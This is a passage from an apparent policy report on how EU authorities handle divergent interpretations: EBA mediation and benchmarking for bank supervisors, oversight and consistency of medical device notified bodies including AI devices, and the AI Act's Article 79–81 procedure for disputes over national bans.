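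The 2023 dispute is a clearer case of two authorities reading the same words differently. Every bank pays into a national fund that compensates depositors if a bank fails. When a bank moves from one country's fund to another's, EU law requires the old fund to hand over the contributions the bank paid in the 12 months before the move. A bank left the Belgian fund for the Spanish one through a merger on 5 March 2021. The EBA's *Decision on the settlement of a disagreement on the transfer of contributions* (2023) lists the payments.

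| Contribution | Bank became liable | Paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2020 | 1 January 2020 | 8 July 2020 | about €330,000 |
| For 2021 | 1 January 2021 | 28 June 2021 | €777,114 |

Belgium's fund handed over only the contribution for 2020. It stressed the word "paid", arguing that only one payment fell within the 12 months and that transferring both would cover two years of contributions. Spain's fund relied on the purpose of the rule. It had taken on the risk of compensating the bank's depositors, so it argued that it should receive the money meant to cover that risk. On Belgium's reading, a fund could keep a year's contribution by sending its invoices after a merger. Belgium's fund replied that Spain's reading also had an odd result, because the number of contributions to hand over would depend on whether a bank left in the first or second half of the year.

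Spain's fund requested mediation on 28 December 2022. The two sides met in February, the conciliation period ended in March, and a panel heard them in June. The Board of Supervisors decided on 26 July 2023, seven months after the request and almost 15 months after Belgium's fund told Spain's how it read the rule. The EBA held that the period a contribution relates to matters more than the date of payment. It told Belgium's fund to transfer an amount equal to the last annual contribution the bank had become liable for before it left, which was the one for 2021. It also ordered both funds to improve their cooperation, because neither had dealt with the transfer until long after the bank had moved (EBA, 2023).

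The decision seems to have had effects beyond this case. According to the EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2025), both funds had changed how they learn of such mergers by 2024. That year the EBA helped another fund with a question about transferred contributions, relying on an earlier mediation and a court judgment.

### Why so few disputes reach the EBA

No authority asked the EBA to mediate in 2025, although the agency ran a training day on mediation that September. Only two disputes have been published in the EBA's history, even though 47 colleges each make several decisions a year. The number may be low because supervisors agree, bargain in private, or prefer not to escalate their disagreements.

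The recovery plans are the best evidence that authorities are reluctant to seek mediation. In 2017 about ten colleges failed to agree fully, and their members still did not use mediation. This may not have been timidity, because when each authority can decide for its own part of the bank, a failed joint decision does it little harm, while a referral means waiting for the EBA and perhaps losing. Under data protection law, by contrast, a lead authority that rejects an objection has to refer the dispute. This rule probably explains part of the difference between nine binding decisions in data protection and two published disputes in banking, and that part is not evidence of how well the supervisors get on.

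Bank supervisors also have to deal with each other repeatedly. The Swedish and Polish authorities may sit together in other colleges, and their heads vote on each other's disputes in the Board of Supervisors. An authority that wins €150 million of extra capital through a formal ruling may find its colleagues less helpful the next time. The parties to the published disputes had less goodwill to lose, because deposit guarantee funds deal with each other mostly when a bank moves. The Belgian and Spanish funds pursued their dispute to the end over less than €800,000, so the amount at stake evidently doesn't decide whether a dispute goes to the EBA.

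Supervisors also bargain in private. On its web page, the EBA lists joint decisions on capital and liquidity among the main subjects of its mediation so far, but neither published dispute concerned those. The authorities probably settled such cases during conciliation, where the rules keep their names out of the reports.

The EBA may also settle some disagreements before they reach a college, by answering written questions about what the banking rules mean. In 2024 it received 329 questions, published answers to 90 and rejected 182. It dealt with over 90% of the questions within its remit in seven months. A published answer gives all supervisors the same reading without ruling against any of them. This works better for a disputed definition than for the Polish add-on, which depends on one bank's loans.

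The colleges' own files could tell the three explanations apart, if somebody compared the authorities' first proposals with what they finally signed.

| Explanation | What the files would contain |
|---|---|
| Agreement | First proposals for a subsidiary already close together |
| Private bargaining | Proposals far apart, then a figure in between, or a concession on capital in return for one on something else |
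| Reluctance to escalate | Proposals far apart, then separate decisions, or one side giving way without new evidence |

The EBA attends some of these meetings and could publish such a comparison without naming banks. Even a yearly count of partial and separate decisions would help. The EBA's report for 2025 gives the number of mediation requests (zero) but not the number of joint decisions that colleges failed to reach.

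### Losses at home and abroad

The Swedish and Polish authorities could agree on every fact about the Polish subsidiary and still want different amounts of capital, because each answers to its own country for the losses.

Suppose extra capital would lower the subsidiary's yearly chance of failing by one percentage point and cost the group's Swedish shareholders €30 million a year. A failure would cost €6 billion in Poland, where the depositors and borrowers are, and €1 billion in Sweden, so the capital would save an expected €60 million a year in Poland and €10 million in Sweden. A supervisor responsible for both countries would require the capital, since the total saving of €70 million exceeds the cost. A Swedish supervisor who counts only Swedish money would refuse, because the capital costs Sweden €20 million a year more than it saves there.

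The same bias can also make a host supervisor too strict. If the capital cost €90 million a year, it would no longer be worth having, but a Polish supervisor who counts only the costs and benefits to Poland would still demand it, because Swedes would bear the cost. So a host supervisor's stricter reading isn't automatically right, just as the federal examiners' harsher ratings weren't automatically right in the American study of rotating bank examiners.

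Beck and Wagner (2016), in *Supranational Supervision*, use a simple model to work out when countries should hand such decisions to a common supervisor. They find that doing so is more likely to be worthwhile when a bank's failure does a lot of damage across borders, because a national supervisor ignores that damage. It is less likely to be worthwhile when the costs of failure differ greatly from country to country, because a common supervisor tends to apply one standard that may not suit any of them.

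Cooperation without a common supervisor also seems to help. In *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2023) collected the cooperation agreements that supervisors in 93 countries had signed with each other. Global banks have subsidiaries in different sets of countries, so the agreements cover more of some banks' foreign business than others'. The economists used these differences to estimate the effect of cooperation, and found that it generally makes banks more stable, with a larger effect where supervisors were stricter and had better information.

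The benefit was smaller for large banks. In a summary for VoxEU, the economists call this a significant downside, since the largest banks pose the greatest risk to financial stability, and they suggest that complex banks may be harder to supervise. Countries also choose their partners. In the working-paper version, which covers 4,278 pairs of countries, Beck and colleagues find more cooperation where the economic case for it is better. The benefit to pairs that signed agreements may therefore overstate what a new agreement would do for a pair that never wanted one. The study also measures whether supervisors cooperate, which is not quite the same as whether they agree on how to read a rule.

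The collapse of Fortis in 2008 is the standard example of cooperation that broke down once losses occurred. Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch financial group with a large business in Luxembourg, and had overstretched itself the year before by buying part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO for €24 billion. On 28 September 2008 the three governments agreed to invest a combined €11.2 billion. The Dutch government never paid its €4 billion share. Instead, it bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion on 3 October, and within days Belgium had taken over the rest of the Belgian bank and arranged to sell most of it to the French bank BNP Paribas.

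The Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together on Fortis for years, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, later concluded that they had judged the bank's situation differently. Depositors in both countries kept their money, but the joint rescue plan lasted only five days. The euro countries have since stopped relying on supervisory colleges among themselves, and the European Central Bank has supervised their largest banks directly since 2014.

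### Giving many banks the same loans

Even when national interests play no part, two supervisors can't easily tell whether a bank holds too little capital or has safer loans than other banks. This is harder because many large banks calculate their own risk weights with statistical models. If one bank reports half the risk of another, its borrowers may be half as risky or its model may underestimate the risk.

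A hypothetical-portfolio exercise rules out the first possibility, that the banks' holdings differ. The organiser gives every bank the same list of imaginary holdings, or of real borrowers that many of the banks know, and each bank runs the list through its own model. Because the list is the same, any remaining differences in the results must come from the models and from how each bank applies the rules.

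The Basel Committee published the best-known exercise of this kind in July 2013, covering 32 large international banks. It concluded that up to three quarters of the variation in the banks' average risk weights reflected real differences in their assets. The rest came from differences in bank and supervisory practices. The choice of method could move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points either way, although most banks were closer to the middle. For the same loans, a bank with €10 billion of capital would report risk-weighted assets of €83 billion under the most generous method and €125 billion under the strictest.

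The method has a weakness. A model built on Swedish companies may give a wrong answer about a Hungarian developer, but the error would do no harm in practice because the bank would never lend to that developer. Banks also know that supervisors will look at the results.

The EBA compares banks' results every year. In June, the EBA (2026) reported that results for market risk, the possible losses on traded assets, were stable and fairly close together. For credit risk, it also studies banks' actual loans, so it has to separate risk from method by other means. It looks mainly at two estimates, the probability that a borrower defaults within a year and the share of the loan the bank then loses.

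To check the default estimates, the EBA (2026) sorted banks into four groups by how many of their borrowers had defaulted over ten years. If the estimates reflected only risk, they would barely overlap between groups. Banks with more defaults did report higher probabilities on average, but the estimates overlapped widely, and for corporate loans the two safest groups were hard to tell apart. The EBA concluded that past defaults alone don't appear to justify the spread. It suspects that the spread also reflects differences in how many years of data the banks use, how they calibrate their models and how large a safety margin they add.

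The loss estimates were even harder to explain. For corporate loans, the amount lent relative to the collateral explained only 15% of the variation between banks, although a bank with more collateral should lose less when a borrower defaults. Among banks with relatively good collateral, estimated losses ranged from about 10% to 40% of the loan. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in losses, because courts in some countries recover money far more quickly than courts in others, and the test didn't account for that.

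The estimates have converged slowly. For corporate loans, the range of default probabilities covering nearly all the banks narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. Estimates from the middle half of the banks hardly changed, so the narrowing came from the outliers. Estimated losses showed no clear trend. The EBA started a programme in 2016 to harmonise the models and expected most of the changes by January 2022, but some banks were not due to finish until 2026.

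National supervisors also have to judge whether a bank that deviates from the others has a good reason. They considered almost half of the estimates adequate. For several types of loan, they judged 10 to 13% of the estimates too low without justification, and rarely more than 5% of them too high. One would expect this imbalance when a lower estimate saves the bank money. In about half of their answers on how they had used the comparison, supervisors said it had not helped them find new underestimates, often because they were already dealing with the problem.

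The EBA also compares supervisors, but with a weaker method. For its 2026 report, 28 authorities supplied data on 286 banks. The banks' overall scores were very similar, with 98% receiving a 2 or a 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, but their capital add-ons varied more. The average add-on was 2.1% of risk-weighted assets, and in some countries it was above 5%. Nine authorities derive the add-on from a broad judgement of the bank, while others mostly use their own benchmarks. Supervisors can evidently agree on how healthy a bank is but disagree about what it has to do as a result.

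The EBA thinks the variation partly reflects real differences between banks and partly the authorities' approaches, but it can't say how much comes from each. To find out, it would have to give all 28 authorities the same file on an imaginary bank and ask each for an add-on. Marino and colleagues ran a similar test with invented documentation for high-risk AI systems. AI authorities could repeat it with their own inspectors before they have any real cases, at little cost and without keeping a company waiting for the result.

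### Supervisors who inspect each other

In a peer review, staff from several authorities and an EU agency examine how other authorities apply a rule. They rate each authority, usually on a scale from "not applied" to "fully applied", and check for changes about two years later. Unlike mediation, a peer review doesn't require a dispute, so it can find differences that no authority has complained about, including those that suit everyone involved but not the public.

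The EBA reviewed the licensing of payment companies. Its follow-up, after a round of recommendations, found that the time to decide on an application still varied widely, from four to six months at the fast end to as much as 27 months in one country. Excluding that country, the median was 9.5 months. All the authorities said they checked that a company was really run from the country where it applied, but they still differed on what proof they accepted. The EBA warned that companies could shop around for the easiest authority.

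Another follow-up, on how authorities vet the buyers of large stakes in banks, had better results. Of 30 authorities, 17 had fallen short in at least one area in 2021, and most had since taken steps to fix the problems. Some kept a middling rating because they had improved their procedures for spotting buyers who secretly act together but could not point to a case in which they had used them. New AI authorities will face the same difficulty, since many will have written procedures long before they have decisions to show.

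Peer review can also be quick. Under the EU's rules for crypto-assets, a company licensed in one member state can offer its services in all of them, so the other countries depend on how carefully the first one checked. Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations* explains that in April 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EBA's counterpart for financial markets, decided to review how Malta had licensed an unnamed crypto company. ESMA published a summary about three months later, on 10 July.

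ESMA reviewed one licence granted by Malta's authority and found that the authority fully met expectations on staff and resources, largely met them on supervision, but only partially met them on licensing, according to BusinessNow.mt. Some material issues were still open when the authority granted the licence. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025) reported that ESMA also told the authorities of all other member states to pay particular attention to certain points when they license crypto-asset service providers. ESMA gave this guidance while most of the licensing was still going on.

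Malta's authority, the MFSA (2025), welcomed the review as confirmation that it was largely meeting expectations and said the review supported Malta's position as a leading jurisdiction. This is a fair description of the overall result, but the lowest rating was for licensing, the step that matters most to other countries because their residents can buy from the company as soon as it has its licence. ESMA's recommendations did not change that licence, so it was up to the MFSA to go back to the company and resolve the open issues.

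## Keeping medical device notified bodies to one standard

In the European Union, a manufacturer of medical devices chooses and pays the organisation that first decides whether its product meets the law. The manufacturer can change this organisation, called a notified body, by signing a new contract, whereas a company must move part of its business to another country to change its lead data protection authority or home bank supervisor. Notified bodies are mostly private companies that compete for customers, so one that reads a duty leniently may win business from stricter ones.

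Suppose a small Irish company makes software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. The Medical Device Regulation, the EU's main law on such products since 2017, requires sufficient clinical evidence that a device is safe and works. One notified body would accept a test on 3,000 old images from two hospitals, while another would want a study in which doctors use the software on new patients. The company could save a year by choosing the first body, and no public authority has yet looked at the file.

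Outsiders can rarely compare such decisions. *From embodiment to evidence*, a study of patients whose metal hip implants failed, points out that the manufacturer compiles the evidence and does not have to publish it. The 2017 law added a public summary for implants and the riskiest devices, but the evidence file stays private.

### Designation and oversight

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to its national authority, but that authority doesn't decide alone. The European Commission appoints a joint assessment team, normally one of its own experts and two from other member states. The team reviews the application and visits the applicant together with the national authority. Once the applicant has corrected any shortcomings, the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of all the member states chaired by the Commission, makes a recommendation, and other countries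 can object to the designation.

The foreign experts take part partly because a national authority may be too lenient with a local applicant, whose designation would bring jobs and give the country's manufacturers a nearby assessor. The experts also notice when applicants in different countries interpret a rule differently. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025) collects issues that came up in joint assessments.

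Many of its answers concern money and independence. A notified body may not link staff pay to assessment results, and even a bonus for general targets can be a problem if it tends to rise with favourable decisions. The joint team therefore samples pay agreements at several levels, from project handlers to the head of certification. Assessors need professional experience with the technology, so many come from the industry. They must normally wait three years before assessing a former employer, and can never assess a device they helped design.

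After a notified body is designated, the national authority audits it at least once a year and reviews a sample of its assessments. A joint team returns for a full reassessment every five years. These checks can catch a body whose reviewers skip steps, but they are less likely to reveal conflicting readings because only one body has judged each file in the sample.

### Changing notified body

A manufacturer can switch notified bodies by agreement with the new body and, where practicable, the old one. The agreement sets the date the new body takes over and how documents are transferred. To limit shopping for a favourable answer, the law bars manufacturers from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose earlier refusals and withdrawals. If a manufacturer withdraws an application, the notified body must tell the others through Eudamed, the EU's medical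 device database.

These rules would matter even if every notified body were careful. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous device, and their mistakes are independent. A manufacturer that could secretly apply to five in turn would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one approval.

A manufacturer can still talk to several bodies before applying to any. In 2012 a committee of British MPs called for a public record of every such approach (UK Parliament, *Tighten safety on medical implants*). EU law doesn't require one, but it limits what a body can offer before an application. The body can explain its fees, timetable and procedure and check the device's risk class. It can't review clinical data or run a trial assessment, because that would count as consultancy. The Irish company therefore couldn't ask whether 3,000 old images would do, although a consultant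 who had taken similar products to both bodies might guess.

Paperwork also discourages switching. The D-A-CH region industry associations (2024), which represent manufacturers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, complain that notified bodies want the same technical file in different structures and formats. They say some reviewers reject cross-references and want the information repeated in each part of the file, and some bodies make manufacturers split up a file to fit their own system. A file tailored to one body is then expensive to take to another. The complaint is plausible, but the associations are an interested party and don't say how many bodies do this. A cost that discourages switching also has some benefit for patients.

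### How far notified bodies differ

The best-known test of notified bodies dates from 2012, when the BMJ, a British medical journal, worked with undercover reporters from the Telegraph newspaper. They invented a hip implant modelled on one recalled over safety in 2010. According to Godlee's *Undercover action* (2012), a note by the journal's editor, the reporters approached 14 of the EU's 78 notified bodies for medical devices and eventually submitted their file to one. That body was happy with the design and confirmed it would approve the implant, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit.

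This was alarming, but it did not establish that the 14 bodies would have passed a dangerous hip, because only one examined the file and it had not yet issued a certificate. The other conversations are evidence of how the bodies sold their services. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that two in Turkey offered to loosen requirements to speed up approval. SGS, another company named in the Telegraph's story, replied that its technical review would have found the problems with an all-metal hip and not approved it. That may be true, since a salesperson's promise doesn't bind a reviewer. To compare the bodies' reviews, the reporters would have had to send the file to all 14, as in the banks' hypothetical-portfolio exercises.

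For *Navigating medical device certification* (2022), Baines, Hoogendoorn and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the UK and the EU about the certification of medical software. Nine came from small companies, five were consultants and three worked for notified bodies. Many, including people from the notified bodies, described significant variation in interpretation, both between bodies and between auditors at the same body. Some of this variation may therefore come from differences in individual strictness, as it did when legal experts scored invented documentation for high-risk AI systems.

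The thresholds for "sufficient" clinical evidence and a "significant" change to a product caused particular confusion. The second threshold would matter to the Irish company whenever it retrained its software. Manufacturers seldom contest an auditor's reading, and one consultant said that "as a manufacturer, you always lose". Baines and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through their own networks, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The interviews are good evidence that both sides notice the variation, but they can't show how often two bodies would decide the same case differently.

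When the evidence for a new device is promising but limited, a notified body can issue a certificate with conditions, which restrict the device's use or require a further study after it goes on sale. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (2025) asked 40 bodies how often they had issued such certificates for high-risk implants between August 2012 and May 2021. Thirteen replied, and three of them had issued at least one. Eleven bodies reported about 2,600 certificates in total, including one body's rough estimate of 1,000. About 1% of these carried conditions.

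One body described three cases in detail. After the further studies, it cancelled one certificate, let one device continue without restrictions and had the third manufacturer keep collecting data. Conditions can evidently work, so it is a pity that only 3 of the 13 bodies had used them. But 27 other bodies did not take part, and the certificates date from before the 2017 law applied. A body whose customers make few novel implants would also have little reason to impose conditions, so the difference between bodies could reflect different customers as well as different readings of the power.

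Manufacturers want more uniformity. *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024), by their trade association MedTech Europe, reports what 96 device makers said would help them most in moving to the new law. The most common answer, given by 28, was clear and aligned requirements within and among notified bodies, followed by predictable timelines with 27. Half of the device makers had seen at least one certificate seriously delayed or refused because the notified body challenged their clinical evidence. MedTech Europe is an interested party, however, and challenges that manufacturers dislike may benefit patients.

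### Volumes, times and refusals

The official figures come from a regular survey of all notified bodies, commissioned by the European Commission. The latest results, in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), include data from all 53 notified bodies up to 28 February 2026. By then, the 52 that assess devices other than laboratory tests had received 31,902 applications under the new law, including 9,724 for changes to existing certificates. They had issued 12,036 certificates for manufacturers' quality management systems and 6,203 for products.

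Most bodies reported that a new certificate takes more than a year from the signing of the contract.

| Time to a new certificate | Bodies, for a quality system only | Bodies, for a quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

Manufacturers are partly responsible for the delays. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Assessment times may also differ between bodies because they review different products, since a pacemaker takes longer to assess than a thermometer.

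The bodies had refused 989 applications, or about 3%. The most common reasons were that the product was outside the body's designation (30%) and that the application was incomplete (25%). These reasons are mostly administrative, and a manufacturer that expects to fail on clinical evidence may withdraw before it is refused. The low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how strict the bodies are.

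Notified bodies don't count refusals the same way. The reported total fell from 1,157 to 918 between August and October 2025 because counting methods changed. Among the 19 bodies that assess laboratory tests, one accounted for 127 of the 145 refusals. That body may be far stricter than the others, attract weaker applications or define refusals more broadly. Its national authority could find out which by reading a sample of the files.

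### Guidance and shared codes

The Medical Device Coordination Group mainly uses guidance to counter divergence. This guidance isn't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. But the 2017 law requires notified bodies to take guidance into consideration, and the group describes its documents as the reading that the authorities in charge have jointly agreed on. It also says that the Court often refers to such guidance, so a notified body that follows it reduces its liability risk.

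The guidance has about the same legal force as an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which national authorities must also take into account. It may be stronger in practice, because the authorities that agreed it also decide whether a notified body keeps its designation. A body that departs from the guidance will probably be questioned about it at its next audit.

The guidance is most precise about how notified bodies should behave. For example, it now lets them discuss more with manufacturers, through a "structured dialogue" about what the law requires but not about how to comply. Once the Irish company has applied, it can discuss early whether its clinical data are sufficient, rather than learn after 18 months that they aren't. But a second notified body could still give a different answer.

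The notified bodies also try to agree among themselves. The law obliges each to take part in a coordination group, and many belong to an association, Team-NB, which has its own code of conduct and best-practice guides. People who review files every day are well placed to write such guides, but they work for competing bodies, and Team-NB can't take away a member's designation. Industry associations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland complain that Team-NB's guide to technical documentation did not settle how to structure a file.

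For certain high-risk devices, a panel of independent experts can also comment on how the notified body assessed the clinical evidence. The associations calculate that the panels gave an opinion on only about 1% of 353 applications in the year to July 2023, and conclude that most of these referrals are a waste of time. With so few opinions, the panels have also had few chances to bring the notified bodies' judgements closer together.

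### Classification disputes and binding rules

Only disagreements about a device's class have a formal route to a public authority. The class depends on the device's risk and determines how thorough the assessment must be. If the Irish company puts its software in a lower class than its notified body does, either can refer the dispute to the authority in Ireland, the manufacturer's country. If another country designated the notified body, the Irish authority must consult that country's authority before deciding. A member state can also ask the Commission to settle a device's class for the whole EU.

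This procedure has a clear outcome but covers a small part of the disagreement. Wrong classification, or a mistake about whether the product was a medical device at all, made up 16% of the recorded reasons for refusal. There is no equivalent procedure for a dispute over whether old X-rays are good enough evidence. The company would have to argue with its notified body, do the extra study, or start again with another notified body and disclose what had happened.

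The Commission has a stronger power over the rules for notified bodies. It can adopt binding legislation on them "to resolve issues of divergent interpretation and of practical application". It used this power to adopt Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977, whose recitals refer to "inconsistent and divergent interpretations" of the rules on price quotations, timelines and certificate renewal.

The Commission proposed the regulation on 12 December 2025 (Team-NB, *Annex VII*, 2025) and published it less than five months later, on 5 May 2026 (Eglovitch, *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*, 2026). It came into force on 25 May, according to the notified body BSI (*Publication of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977 Revision of Annex VII*, 2026). The process was quick for a binding EU rule, although the 2017 law had by then applied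 for five years.

A notified body now has 30 days to review an application and sign the contract, and 120 days to audit a quality management system, according to *Europe legislates more formal processes and timelines related notified bodies*, from the consultancy Emergo by UL. It must also warn the manufacturer before the price rises more than 10% above the estimate. These periods can be paused, so manufacturers that send incomplete files may still wait a long time. The regulation should make notified bodies easier to compare on price and speed. It doesn't set how much clinical evidence is enough, so two bodies could meet every deadline and still require different studies of the fracture software.

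### Stricter designation after the breast implant scandal

The rules for notified bodies became much stricter after a breast implant scandal. In 2010 it emerged that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling its implants with unapproved silicone. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system and announced its inspections in advance. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules.

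In 2013 the European Commission introduced joint assessments and recommended unannounced audits, and the 2017 law made both permanent. The number of notified bodies under the old rules fell from 75 to 58 over several years, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*. All notified bodies then had to qualify again under the new law, and only 11 had done so by February 2020.

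In the shortage that followed, staff at one notified body told Baines and colleagues that it could serve only 60 to 65% of its existing clients. The EU repeatedly postponed the date by which older devices must comply, and some high-risk implants now have until the end of 2027. The number of notified bodies recovered to 39 by spring 2023 and 53 by March 2026. A lack of staff or other resources accounted for only about 6% of the recorded reasons for refusal in the latest survey, and in 65% of cases the manufacturer had a contract within two months. Manufacturers now seem to have less trouble getting a contract, but getting a certificate still takes a long time.

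It is harder to tell whether the stricter regime made the bodies more consistent, because nobody measured their consistency before and after. Stricter designation probably removed the worst of them. But in 2026 the Commission still found divergent interpretations serious enough to legislate against, and *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification* (Gemmell, 2026) lists inconsistent interpretation among manufacturers' problems. The shortage may even have helped for a while, since a body with all the work it can handle has little reason to attract customers with leniency. If so, that incentive could return as capacity grows.

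### AI in medical devices

Notified bodies already certify AI under device law, ahead of the AI Act's high-risk duties. In late 2024 Team-NB adopted a common questionnaire on AI in medical devices, building on an earlier one by German notified bodies. Assessors use it to review a product's whole life, including staff skills, data collection and labelling, model training and evaluation, and monitoring after sale.

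With the questionnaire, two notified bodies would at least ask the Irish company about the same topics. Both might ask why its test images represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the software. One might then accept images from two Irish hospitals, while the other insisted on images from several countries and types of X-ray machine. They could disagree because the questionnaire leaves most of the thresholds for passing to assessors' judgement, which is probably sensible for products as varied as fracture detectors and insulin pumps.

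In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board jointly published guidance on how device law and the AI Act apply together. In general, AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires a notified body to assess the product. The fracture software would be high-risk because software that informs diagnosis is in at least the second-lowest of device law's four main risk classes, where assessment by a notified body is compulsory. The manufacturer can put the tests and documents for both laws into one file.

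A manufacturer that gets its software into the lowest class therefore usually avoids both the notified body and the AI Act's high-risk duties. An investor told Baines and colleagues that unclear rules can be an advantage because "you can build your own story" about belonging in that class. If the classification were wrong, no notified body would see the file, so someone would have to notice the mistake after the product went on sale.

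Notified bodies will also need a designation under the AI Act. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 amendments to the Act, is meant to spare them a second full procedure. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) provides for a single application and a unified assessment where the product's own legislation sets up such a procedure. A body designated under several product laws would need to apply for AI designation only once.

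The text also lets existing notified bodies assess high-risk AI in the products they already cover for 18 months, under certain conditions, without the new designation. The amendments were in place by summer 2026, so this period should end in early 2028. The AI Act's duties for medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, and a certificate for a quality system and product usually takes 13 to 18 months or longer. If AI assessments take as long, manufacturers will need a suitable body by the first half of 2027. They will want to know that it can finish the assessment, because a body that delays applying for AI designation might have to stop partway through when the 18 months end.

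The joint teams used under medical device law are a useful precedent for designating notified bodies for AI, but assessors with the right skills may be scarce. One interviewee at a medical device notified body complained that notified bodies, consultancies and manufacturers were all "fishing in the same pond" for staff. Specialists in testing AI models have even more potential employers.

### The revision of device law

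On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed COM(2025) 1023, a broad revision of device law. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists lighter classification rules for some devices, a special path for breakthrough products and an end to the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. Ending the cycle would free assessors' time, but it would also remove a regular occasion to re-examine old decisions.

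In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection organisations, objects that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits. Its members sell such audits, so it has an interest in keeping them. Still, the need for surprise visits was one of the main lessons of the breast implant scandal, and the case for dropping them would be stronger if somebody had shown that they find few problems.

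The revision isn't yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states have also taken a position. The TÜV-Verband welcomes parts of it but warns that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. In September 2026, Trevino expected that the chance to influence the text would end that autumn.

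The Commission's proposal would also move medical devices into the group of products, such as cars and aircraft, to which most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. Requirements for AI in those products come through their own legislation instead. If lawmakers accept this, notified bodies that assess only medical devices may not need an AI designation, and the Irish company would have to look in device law for the tests its software must pass.

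## How the EU AI Act settles disagreements between authorities

Under the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority can ban an AI system from its own market without consulting anyone first. If an authority in another country objects, the European Commission decides whether the ban was justified. Unlike EU data protection law, the Act has no lead authority, and the AI Board does not vote on the case. The Commission's AI Office is the only supervisor for a smaller group of systems, mainly those of the largest AI companies.

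### A ban in one country

The duties for hiring software begin on 2 December 2027. Suppose the company with the CV sorter puts a redesigned version on sale in Austria and Portugal in January 2028. Portugal's authority accepts the test report, but Austria's authority thinks the company should have tested which applicants fall below the recruiters' cut-off.

*Article 79*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the first steps. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must check it against all the Act's requirements. EU product law defines such a risk as one that exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable, so Austria has to interpret that phrase to decide whether it must check the system. Because the suspected harm is discrimination, Austria also has to cooperate with its fundamental rights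 bodies. The article sets no deadline for the check.

If Austria finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, Austria must restrict or ban the system on its market and notify the Commission and the other member states. The notification must describe the alleged breach, the risk, the measure and the company's arguments.

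Other authorities then have three months to object. According to the European Commission's *Article 81*, the Commission can also open a case itself if it considers the ban contrary to EU law. It consults Austria and the company, and must decide within six months of Austria's notification. If the alleged breach is a prohibited practice, such as social scoring, authorities have 30 days to object and the Commission has 60 days to decide. The example below shows both timetables with invented dates.

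| Step | High-risk CV sorter | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Austria orders a correction | 6 March 2028 | 6 March 2028 |
| Latest date for the correction | 27 March | 27 March |
| Austria bans the system and notifies the others | 3 April | 3 April |
| Last day for objections | 3 July | 3 May |
| Last day for the Commission's decision | 3 October | 2 June |

The Commission's six months include the three months for objections, so if Portugal objects on the last day, the Commission has only three months left. From Austria's order to the decision, the dispute lasts seven months at most, about as long as the fastest of the EDPB's nine binding cases took from draft to final decision. But Article 81 sets no consequence for a late decision. Until the Commission decides, employers in Portugal can keep buying the CV sorter while employers in Austria can't.

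Authorities can already use this procedure for some systems. A recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* extends it to prohibited systems, and to systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. The first dispute may be over an app that makes non-consensual intimate images, since the ban on such apps took effect on 2 December 2026. If an authority notified a measure against one in mid-December and another authority objected, the Commission's decision would be due in mid-February.

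### Silence and quiet compliance

If neither the Commission nor another authority objects in time, Austria's ban counts as justified. The other authorities must then make sure that appropriate restrictions apply in their own markets, so Portugal can't go on accepting the test report. This spares 27 countries from investigating the same dangerous product, but an understaffed authority may enforce a reading it has never examined. The rule also slightly favours strict readings, because objecting to a ban takes work.

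The company can prevent a ruling by giving in. If it corrects the CV sorter within the 15 working days, Austria has no ban to notify and Portugal has nothing to object to. The company must make the same correction to every copy it has supplied in the EU, so the product follows Austria's reading in Portugal too, although nobody has decided that this reading is right. Many small companies would probably prefer this to losing the Austrian market for half a year.

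A company that thinks Austria's authority is wrong has a right to be heard, but it can't ask the Commission for a decision. To get one, it would have to refuse to make the correction, accept the ban and hope that another authority objects.

### What the Commission decides

The Commission decides whether Austria's ban is justified. If it finds the ban justified, all member states must take appropriate restrictive measures, such as withdrawing the system from their markets. If it finds the ban unjustified, Austria must lift it.

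A yes-or-no answer works well when the authorities disagree about whether the CV sorter breaks the law, but less well when they disagree about the remedy. The Commission might agree that the company should have tested the cut-off but think a total ban went too far. It would presumably have to call the ban unjustified, and a provider who heard only the outcome might conclude that the test is unnecessary.

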